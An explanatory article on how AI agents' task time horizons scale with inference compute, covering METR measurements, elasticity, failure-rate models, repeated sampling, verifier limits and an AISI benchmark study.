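# Returns to inference compute: how AI time horizons grow with compute in different kinds of task

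## Time horizon, inference compute and how returns are measured

Inference compute is the computation an AI model uses to work on a task, as distinct from the computation used to train it. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, and it can often finish longer tasks when its operators let it use more compute. In some domains, doubling the compute nearly doubles the length of the tasks an agent can finish, while in others it makes almost no difference. Forecasters care about this variation because anyone with money can give an existing model more compute today, while a better model takes months to arrive.

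Measuring the returns to inference compute requires measuring both the compute an agent uses and the length of task it can complete. The usual measure of task length is the time horizon, which METR, a research non-profit, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%.

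### From timed people to a fitted curve

METR first measures how long tasks take people. It contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives them the same instructions as the agents, and asks them to finish as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Kwa and colleagues gathered more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. People took about three seconds to pick the shell script out of four file names, and about eight hours to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, with a thirtyfold gain as the target.

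Each agent then tries every task about eight times, and a program scores the runs. METR turns every score into a success or a failure and fits a logistic curve for each agent:

p = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracketed term is zero, so p is one half.

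Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, which is roughly the average on METR's software tasks according to *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, METR's follow-up from July 2025. Each doubling of task length then cuts the odds of success by a factor of about 1.8, so the agent succeeds on 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. The gap is similar for real agents. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR's 2025 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5, as relayed by the forum user tdko in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

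Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

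An agent's horizon also depends on the distribution of tasks used to measure it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines a success curve as the agent's average chance of success over all tasks of length t in a given distribution, and the horizon as the length at which that curve passes through the chosen probability.

### The latest figures and how firm they are

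METR last updated its figures on 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations of public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported the main results, drawing partly on The Information. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The time horizon of frontier models doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months.

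By then METR's existing task set had run short of hard tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (TH1.1, 2026) has 228 tasks, and only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of these and estimated the rest. Since May 2026 it has warned that measurements above 16 hours on this set are unreliable. The updated set, TH2, adds much longer tasks, but most of its human times are also estimates, as Faisal notes. A horizon of a work week therefore depends heavily on how long experts think a person would need.

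Estimates for individual models were already imprecise at shorter time horizons. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes on TH1.1, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. When METR moved from its first task set to TH1.1, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human completion times, which METR treats as exactly known. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the variation between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

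Time horizons also depend on whose working time is used to measure the tasks. On a small set of METR's own code changes, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Faisal cites, used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes and nine minutes on real-world tasks. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher.

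Measuring returns, though, depends less on the level of a horizon than on its ratio to another horizon, and ratios are more reliable. Kwa and colleagues observed that errors are highly correlated between models, since an unusually easy batch of tasks raises every model's horizon, and they were more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Ratios should also be reliable when one agent runs the same tasks at two budgets, because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor cancels out.

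An error that changes with task length does not cancel out. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which would distort the time scale. Nguyen and Fithian found a different distortion when they estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line (on a log scale) elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. An agent whose horizon lies in the flat stretch will seem to get an excellent return on extra compute, partly because of how the horizon is measured.

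### Tokens, budgets and dollars

Evaluators usually measure inference compute in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A token budget is the most tokens an agent may use on one task before the evaluator stops it. Token counts work well for comparing runs of the same model but poorly for comparing different models, because a large model does more computation per token than a small one. Measuring in dollars avoids this problem, but prices also reflect the provider's margins and discounts. Dollar costs can also be compared with wages. The cost ratio is the cost of the AI's inference on a task divided by what a person would earn for doing it, so an agent that spends $20 on a job worth $200 in wages has a cost ratio of 0.1.

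Each horizon METR publishes is measured at a single, generous budget. Agents work up to a token and time limit, and METR checks afterwards whether the budget was sufficient. In July 2025, METR said it gave models enough compute for their performance to level off. A horizon measured this way lies near the saturation point, beyond which more compute barely lengthens it. Because this gives only one point on the curve of horizon against compute, finding the slope requires running the same model at several budgets and fitting a horizon to each.

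An operator can spend extra compute in series, on one longer attempt, or in parallel, on many separate attempts. In a serial run, the agent can build on what it has already learned. METR thinks of long tasks as serial work, such as debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour maths problems are not a thousand-hour task in METR's sense, because a thousand people could each do one.

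The usual score for parallel attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If every attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is one half, four attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success. But p differs from task to task, and averaging it first greatly overstates the benefit of repeated attempts. Suppose an agent always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and has an even chance on the rest, roughly as GPT-5 did near its horizon. Its average success rate is still 50%, but four attempts raise it only to 65%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 67%. Treating the success rates on METR's curve as if they applied to every task would overstate the benefit even more. With β at 0.6, eight independent attempts would appear to lengthen the 50% horizon sixteenfold.

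The ceiling in real data is probably softer than this. METR makes only six to eight runs per task, and an agent with a 5% chance of solving a task will fail six times in a row about 74% of the time. Given a hundred attempts, the agent would very likely solve it at least once. Someone must then find a correct answer among the hundred, so pass@k is a realistic measure only on tasks where a quick, reliable test can identify one.

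### Elasticity

The elasticity of the time horizon is the percentage by which it grows for each 1% of extra compute. On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes it is the slope of the curve. Between two measurements one can compute it as

elasticity = log(h₂ / h₁) / log(C₂ / C₁)

where C is compute. If a budget of one million tokens gives a horizon of two hours and four million gives three hours, the elasticity over that range is log 1.5 / log 4, or about 0.29.

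The table shows three imaginary agents that all start with a one-hour horizon. The first has an elasticity of 1 throughout and the second an elasticity of 1/3. The third agent's horizon grows logarithmically, gaining a fixed 30 minutes each time its compute doubles.

| Compute | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1/3 | Logarithmic growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1× | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 2× | 2 hours | 1.26 hours | 1.5 hours |
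| 8× | 8 hours | 2 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 64× | 64 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 512× | 512 hours | 8 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 4,096× | 4,096 hours | 16 hours | 7 hours |

With an elasticity of 1, the agent's cost rises in proportion to task length, as wages do, so the ratio of agent cost to human cost stays constant. With an elasticity of 1/3, doubling the horizon takes eight times the compute. Wages for the longer task only double, so the cost ratio quadruples. At that elasticity, an agent that starts at a hundredth of the human cost reaches parity once its tasks are ten times longer.

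Under logarithmic growth, elasticity falls as compute increases. In this example, it falls from 0.72 at the start to 0.18 when the horizon reaches four hours and about 0.10 at seven hours. Up to 64 times the starting compute, the horizons of the second and third agents differ by at most about a quarter. Given how wide METR's intervals are, it would be hard to tell the two agents apart in an experiment over that range, even though their horizons diverge considerably at higher compute. One agent may also pass from one kind of growth to another. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that there are two regimes, one with near-linear returns and the other with far poorer returns.

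### Why a success rate is not enough

Most published experiments on inference compute report the share of a benchmark that an agent solves at each compute budget. That share often rises roughly linearly with the log of compute. The implications for the time horizon depend on which tasks are in the benchmark, so a straight line does not necessarily mean a steady return.

Suppose an agent solves every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, and is tested on two benchmarks of ten tasks each. Task lengths double from 1 minute to 512 minutes in the first benchmark, and rise in one-hour steps from 1 hour to 10 hours in the second. Suppose also that the agent solves one more task on each benchmark every time its compute doubles. Plots of its score against the logarithm of compute then look identical for the two benchmarks, each a straight line rising ten percentage points per doubling.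 But each doubling of compute doubles the horizon on the first benchmark, an elasticity of 1, and adds an hour to it on the second, which is logarithmic growth.

The slope β causes the same problem where success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. If doubling compute raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 56% on tasks of one fixed length, the horizon has about doubled when β is 0.25, giving an elasticity close to 1, but the elasticity is only about 0.4 when β is 0.6.

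In its July 2025 survey of nine benchmarks, METR found that β varies widely between domains. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, human time strongly predicted difficulty for AI, with a β much higher than 0.6. The link was weak on Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, for which METR used video length in place of human time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. By extrapolation, its score would drop below 50% only on videos more than 1,000 minutes long. METR suspected that a question about a long video needs no more steps than one about a short video. Price was also a poor stand-in for human time on the freelance programming benchmark SWE-Lancer, where the success of OpenAI's o1 did not correlate significantly with what the job paid.

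METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models on it had a β below 0.25. When the slope is that shallow, raising the success rate by a few percentage points makes the estimated horizon several times longer, so any elasticity calculated from such horizons would be mostly an artefact of the fit.

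## Theory: why returns may stay linear or fall away

In early 2026, Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described the two regimes in the blog post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. The post plots the length of task that an AI completes half the time against the budget for the task. A person's line is straight by definition, because wages rise in proportion to working time. Greenblatt expects an AI model's line to start with roughly the same slope, because longer tasks take more tokens. Past some length, the model's curve bends, and each further gain takes a larger multiple of compute. A better model does the same work at somewhat lower cost and stays near-linear up to longer tasks.

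Greenblatt drew these curves from invented numbers to illustrate an expectation. They were meant to separate two reasons why agents now use more compute per task. Relative to what a person would cost, an agent may be spending the same amount on bigger jobs, or it may be spending more. Greenblatt suspected that bigger jobs explained most of the progress in 2025, disagreeing with the philosopher Toby Ord, who had analysed the costs.

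Growth past the bend depends on the task. Greenblatt says in a footnote that the horizon may stop growing or may keep growing with much worse returns. The examples of continued growth are software optimisation with easily checked results and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. An agent can always spend more compute on such tasks, but it may be at "an exponential disadvantage relative to humans". Greenblatt also expects a wide range, particularly in easy-to-check domains, where returns are well below linear but still significant. For example, eight times the compute might double the horizon, an elasticity of 1/3.

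The post gives no mechanism for these slopes, but a few simple models of how agents fail can produce all of them. The models differ mainly in how errors accumulate and how soon they are caught.

### Errors over many steps

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is then pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set this equal to a chosen success rate s and solved for the horizon, counted in steps:

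H = ln s / ln p

The 50% horizon is 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 138 steps when p is 0.995. When errors are rare, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. The same improvement would barely change scores on a benchmark of short questions.

This formula leaves out compute, which could matter in two ways. If an agent runs out of budget long before it is likely to make a mistake, the budget sets the limit. A task with twice as many steps takes twice as many tokens, so returns are linear. Once mistakes set the limit, extra compute helps only by making each step more accurate. If quadrupling the compute spent on a step halves its error rate, doubling the horizon takes four times as much compute on each of twice as many steps, or eight times as much in total, which matches Greenblatt's example exactly. More generally, if the error rate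 falls as compute per step to the power −a, the elasticity of the horizon is a / (1 + a). This is always below 1, and it is 1/2 when doubling the compute per step halves the error rate.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant during the task and that the agent never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues made these assumptions for illustration, then tested how models behave. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models got the first step right every time, but the accuracy of even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first.

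Accuracy per turn declined as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100. A mistake therefore raised the chance of another one, even in larger models. When agents of this kind have high first-step accuracy, the formula overstates how long a task they can complete.

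Models that reason before answering did not show this effect. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even two steps in a single turn. R1, the reasoning model built on it, completed 200, and GPT-5 completed more than 1,000. That is a far better return than an elasticity of 1/3, but R1 also had training that V3 lacked, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of compute. Combining the outputs of parallel runs did not reproduce the gains from using a larger model.

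### The price of starting again

Ord's model replaces steps with minutes of human working time. In Ord's *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length T is

P(success) = 2^(−T/h)

The horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord's rationale is that a task consists of many subtasks and the agent must succeed at all of them. Dividing the task more finely doesn't change the result, because the subtasks' probabilities of success still multiply to the same product.

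Under this model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Ord judged that the model's curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, with one fewer parameter, but did not formally compare them.

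The half-life model gives a simple account of the exponential disadvantage. Take an agent with a half-life of one hour and a task of eight hours, and suppose that a test can check only the finished result. One attempt in 256 succeeds. The agent has no way of knowing that an attempt has gone wrong until it ends, so every attempt costs eight hours' worth of work, and a success costs 2,048 hours' worth on average. In general, the expected cost is

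T × 2^(T/h)

Suppose a test can check each hour's work, and the agent keeps whatever passes. Each hour then takes two attempts on average, so the whole task takes 16 hours of work instead of 2,048. With a check every two hours it takes 32 hours, and with a check every four hours it takes 128. If m is the time between checks, the expected amount of work is T × 2^(m/h), which is linear in the length of the task.

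The formula for a single final check produces both of Greenblatt's regimes without any change in the agent's behaviour. Its elasticity is 1 / (1 + 0.69 × T/h), which is 0.94 for tasks a tenth of a half-life long, 0.59 at one half-life, 0.33 at three and 0.15 at eight. For long tasks, growth is close to logarithmic, and each doubling of compute adds slightly less than one half-life to the length of task the agent can finish.

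Frequent checks remove the exponential only if passing a check means real progress. Lean can confirm that a lemma (an intermediate result in a proof) is true, but the lemma may still be useless for proving the theorem. A test can show that a program has become 2% faster, but not that its design rules out a further tenfold gain. The time between informative checks may therefore be much longer than the time between formal ones. This would explain how returns could be very poor even in a domain with a perfect checker.

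### Voting on every step

Where no test is available, an agent can sometimes check a step by repeating it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, broke a task into single steps and had a model answer each step several times, until one answer led all the others by a set number of votes. In the worst case, where all the wrong votes go to one rival answer, the chance of choosing correctly is

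1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵛ)

where v is the required lead. If p is 0.99, a lead of four votes cuts the error rate from one in a hundred to about one in 96 million, at a cost of about four calls per step. A task of a million steps would then succeed about 99% of the time. Without voting, the agent would almost certainly fail within the first thousand steps.

The lead in votes needed to keep overall reliability constant grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Total compute for s steps is therefore proportional to s × ln s, so at a million steps the elasticity of task length with respect to compute is 0.93. This near-linear growth is lost if the votes are too far apart. Meyerson and colleagues showed that when each agent performs m steps before a vote, compute rises exponentially with m, because two correct runs must match on every step.

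They tried the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, made all of them correctly when each move needed a three-vote lead.

The puzzle suits the method unusually well because its steps were already defined and the prompt contained a winning strategy, which the model had only to carry out. Voting also works only if the right answer is the most common one and the model rarely repeats an error when it tries a step again. Meyerson and colleagues had the model answer 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and it never got the same step wrong both times. Even so, one step in the full run took 18 rounds of voting. They discarded answers that were badly formatted or too long, mainly because these were signs of errors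 that tend to recur together. In a software project, where part of the difficulty is deciding what the steps should be, several copies of one model may well make the same mistake, and voting would then select it.

### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

Ord has since given up the constant failure rate. The analyst Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter, the shape κ:

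P(success) = 2^(−(T/h)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is Ord's model. When κ is below 1, the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this result and put the typical κ at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower failure rates throughout a task but about the same κ.

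The shape strongly affects how much work retrying takes. The table gives the expected hours of work per success for an agent with a one-hour horizon, assuming that all tasks of a given length are equally hard.

| Task length | Final check only, κ = 1 | Final check only, κ = 0.6 | Check after every hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 hours | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 hours | 64 | 20 | 8 |
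| 8 hours | 2,048 | 89 | 16 |
| 16 hours | 1,048,576 | 621 | 32 |

With κ at 0.6, the elasticity at eight hours is 0.41 rather than 0.15. It still falls as tasks get longer, but so slowly that researchers testing a modest range of budgets could mistake the curve for a power law.

Hamilton found that METR's logistic curve fits slightly better still. Ord mildly prefers the Weibull because he considers it more plausible before looking at the data. The two curves are close around the 50% horizon but far apart at high reliability, where the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's.

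But none of these fits shows that an agent's failure rate falls while it works. Ord (2025) pointed out that tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty. If they do, the successes on longer tasks come mostly from the easy ones, and the combined curve flattens even if the failure rate on each task never changes. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a logistic curve like METR's could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant failure rate whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, as it is in most of METR's measurements. The same curve could also come from tasks on which the failure rate rises as the agent works.

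Repeated runs help to separate these explanations. If tasks of the same length were equally hard, an agent's runs at one task would often have different outcomes. Nguyen and Fithian, whom Zhao cites, found that 83% of METR's sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected under independence, so the differences between tasks are large. Zhao also considered a published estimate of how much the 50% horizon shrinks when four runs in a row must all succeed. In Zhao's model, that estimate implies a κ of about 1.6, which means a rising failure rate.

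That conclusion also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested the equivalent assumption on an artificial task with two open models, and it failed in all four experiments. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that the short and long versions shared. Much of the effect came from longer lists in the prompt. METR's tasks may differ in this respect, but for now their data cannot show whether the failure rate rises, falls or stays the same during a task.

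The answer affects how many attempts a task needs, which depends on that task's own success rate rather than the average. With κ at 0.6, the success rate on eight-hour tasks in the table is 9%, so a success takes about 11 attempts on average if every task has that rate. If the agent instead succeeds 17.8% of the time on half of the tasks and 0.1% of the time on the other half, the average success rate is still 9%. But a success then takes about 6 attempts on the first half and 1,000 on the second, an average of about 500. The gentler Weibull column may therefore be too optimistic for anyone who has to finish a particular task.

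### Recovering from mistakes

In all of these models an uncorrected mistake is fatal, so the horizon is finite. Recovery changes this. Suppose an agent makes errors at a rate ε per step and repairs a fraction r of them before they do lasting damage. Only the remaining errors end the task, so the 50% horizon is approximately

H = 0.69 / (ε × (1 − r))

If ε is 1%, an agent that never recovers has a horizon of 69 steps. Repairing 90% of errors extends it to about 690 steps, and repairing 99% to about 6,900. As r approaches 1, the horizon grows without limit. Repairs take up a roughly fixed share of the work, so returns to compute stay linear throughout. A forum post, *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, adds that the horizon remains finite as long as there is any chance of an error beyond repair. It could still be longer than any task of practical interest.

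People may do better than AI models on long tasks because they are better at correcting earlier mistakes. About half of METR's human attempts succeeded at the 1.5-hour mark, which under a constant failure rate would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested this explanation, but noted that combining people of different ability would also make success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

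Tests of whether AI agents recover from their own errors give mixed results. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents recovered from a substantial share of their errors without help, typically within two steps. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports much worse results for agents that operate a computer's applications. When agents were returned to the middle of their own failed runs and continued without a hint, the best models recovered 22–24% of the time, and no model recovered from a planning error. GPT-5.5 completed 85% of tasks from a clean start and the weakest model completed 5%, but GPT-5.5 noticed that something was wrong only 17.5 percentage points more often than the weakest model did.

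The two results are compatible. Failed runs contain the errors that the agent had already failed to fix, and these are harder to fix than errors in general. A mistyped command produces an error message on the next step, while a bad plan can produce plausible results for hours. If r were 0.23 for all errors, recovery would lengthen the horizon by only 30%. If agents repair nearly all their small slips and almost none of their planning errors, the horizon depends on how often they plan badly, and more compute for execution will not help much.

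Agents sometimes have the evidence they need but don't use it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The original fault typically appeared 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Returning to a saved state would have been enough to recover in only 35 of the 95 runs. In many of the others, the fault lay in a plan that the agent would have followed again. The sample contains only failures, so it can't be used to estimate r, but it suggests that saving checkpoints is a poor substitute for checking whether the plan still makes sense.

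### Many attempts at tasks of mixed difficulty

Parallel attempts are the easiest form of extra compute to study, and their results follow a regular curve in several domains. Brown (2025), in *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem. Coverage, which is pass@k averaged over the problems, often rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples. On a set of competitive programming problems, coverage for Google's small Gemma 2B model rose from 0.02% to 7.1%.

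This is odd, because the pass@k formula implies that the chance of failing all k attempts at one problem shrinks exponentially with k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this decline on each of 128 maths problems. Across the whole set, however, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of k, which is much slower.

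The explanation is that easy problems are solved within a few attempts, and those that remain are increasingly the ones with a tiny chance of success. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 50% after one attempt, 10% after nine and 1% after 99. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of problems with success rate p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero, the negative logarithm of the average success rate after k attempts falls as k^(−b). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. The exponent therefore depends on how many nearly impossible problems a benchmark contains.

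A power law in coverage does not imply a power law in the time horizon. For example, an agent with a half-life of one hour might face a benchmark in which half the tasks are longer than one hour, a quarter are longer than two, an eighth are longer than three, and so on. Its success rates across tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the share of tasks left unsolved after k attempts follows the power law 1/(k + 1). But the length of task it has a 50% chance of solving rises only from 1 hour with one attempt to 3.8 hours with nine and 7.2 hours with 99. This horizon grows logarithmically, by about an hour each time the number of attempts doubles, as the half-life model implies.

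Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured how far an average success rate overstates the benefit of repeated attempts. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 27% per attempt on 128 competition maths problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The success rates on individual problems imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of them. Attempts at a given problem may well be independent, but if the problem is hard for the model, each has the same low chance of success. Switching to another model helps less than one might hope, since the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80.

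Without a reliable test for correct answers, much of the coverage is wasted. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage on the maths problems reached 98%, but accuracy from choosing the most common answer levelled off at about 43%. Brown found many problems on which only a handful of samples in 10,000 were correct. More sampling produces more of these rare correct answers but does not increase their share of the samples, so a majority vote still will not select them.

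An imperfect checker also imposes a ceiling. Let τ be the chance that it accepts a correct answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the agent submits a random answer from those the checker accepts, then as the number of attempts grows, Iyengar showed, the chance that the submitted answer is correct approaches

τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. Resampling can then raise the success rate to at most 50% on a task that the agent solves once in a hundred attempts, and to at most 9% on one that it solves once in a thousand. Under the half-life model, this puts a hard limit on the 50% horizon. When p falls to about f, half of all accepted answers are wrong. If f is 1%, this happens on tasks 6.7 half-lives long, and more resampling can't extend the horizon past that length. Cutting f a hundredfold, to 0.01%, only doubles the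 limit, to 13.3 half-lives.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such ceilings in practice. They took programs that had passed a benchmark's standard tests and ran more thorough tests on them. Weaker models' programs were more likely to pass the standard tests while being wrong, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Stroebl and colleagues named proof checkers as an exception, since any proof that passes is certain to be correct. For formal proofs f is effectively zero, so this ceiling disappears, but getting a correct proof by luck still takes T × 2^(T/h) compute.

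### Optimisation and the best of many draws

Optimisation tasks have no single right answer. An agent trying to speed up a program can measure every version and keep the fastest, so the return on more attempts depends on how quickly the best result improves as the number of attempts grows.

Suppose each attempt yields an independent score from a normal distribution. The best of n scores is, for large n, about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. The exact expected values are 1.54 standard deviations for ten attempts, 3.24 for a thousand and 4.86 for a million. Raising the best score from two standard deviations above the average to three takes about 17 times as many attempts, and raising it from four to five takes about 110 times as many. If each hour of work raised a person's score by the same amount, a million attempts would match only 1.5 times as many human hours as a thousand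 attempts.

But people also run out of easy improvements. *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* proposes a model in which the diminishing returns of people and AI cancel out completely. Each task has n_T draws and each AI model has n_M, all from the same distribution, and the AI succeeds if its best draw beats the task's. Each of the n_M + n_T draws is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of success is n_M / (n_M + n_T), whatever the shape of the distribution. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of the number of draws, much like the one METR fits. If a task that takes a person twice as long has twice as many draws, and twice the compute gives the AI twice as many, the horizon grows linearly with compute, even though the best draw improves by steeply diminishing amounts for both the person and the AI.

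The same reasoning works when the AI and the person improve at different rates. Suppose both scores rise with the logarithm of effort:

human score = a + b × ln t
AI score = c + d × ln C

Here t is the person's working time and C is the AI's compute. Define the horizon as the time a person needs to match the AI's score. Setting the two scores equal gives

t = constant × C^(d/b)

If the person's score rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of time, and the AI's with each doubling of compute, the horizon is a power of compute. The elasticity is the AI's slope divided by the person's. If the person gains three points per doubling and the AI gains one, the AI needs three doublings to match one of the person's, so doubling the horizon takes eight times the compute, as in Greenblatt's example. If the person instead gains a fixed number of points per hour, each additional hour of horizon multiplies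 the compute required by a fixed factor, so the compute required grows exponentially with the horizon. A flat score curve for the AI is therefore not evidence of poor returns until someone has measured how the human curve rises on the same task.

These results depend on the shape of the curves and on how the agent searches. Extra draws help much more if the distribution has a heavier tail than the normal, and hardly at all if the program is already close to the limits of its hardware. Independent draws also poorly describe an agent that keeps its best version and works from there. If each round of ten attempts started from the previous winner and the spread of possible improvements stayed the same, 100 rounds would gain 154 standard deviations, compared with 3.24 for a thousand independent attempts. No real program has that much room for improvement, and later gains are usually harder to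 find than early ones. But as long as improvements build on one another, serial compute can give near-linear returns on a task where parallel compute gives almost none.

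## Experiments that raise the token budget across benchmarks

In theory, returns to inference compute can range from linear to almost none, depending on how errors build up and how soon an agent can catch them. The broadest test on real benchmarks is a June 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how scores on seven benchmarks change as agents use more tokens. It reports success rates rather than time horizons, so it shows where extra compute helps but does not give elasticities directly.

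### Seven benchmarks with large budgets

In the main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks. The models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In TerminalBench, agents do jobs on a command line. In SWE-Bench Pro, they make changes to real software projects, and in FrontierMath, they answer expert-level maths problems with a short program. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains expert questions from many academic fields. In HealthBench, models reply to medical conversations, and an AI grader scores each reply against criteria written by doctors. Agents could run code on the first three benchmarks but had no tools on HLE or HealthBench.

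For cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues reused earlier AISI data from two benchmarks. The first has 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which an agent breaks into a system to find a hidden string, with data for ten models. The second, The Last Ones, is a single simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with data for five models.

The cap on total tokens per run ranged from 5 million on HLE to 100 million on The Last Ones, and was 50 million on the capture-the-flag tasks. When a run's working context passed 130,000 tokens, the software around the model replaced the earlier turns with a summary written by the model, so that the run could continue. An agent could submit up to 999 answers per run. After each one, it received a prompt suggesting that it refine the answer or try something quite different. An AI judge ended the run if three submissions in a row amounted to the same answer.

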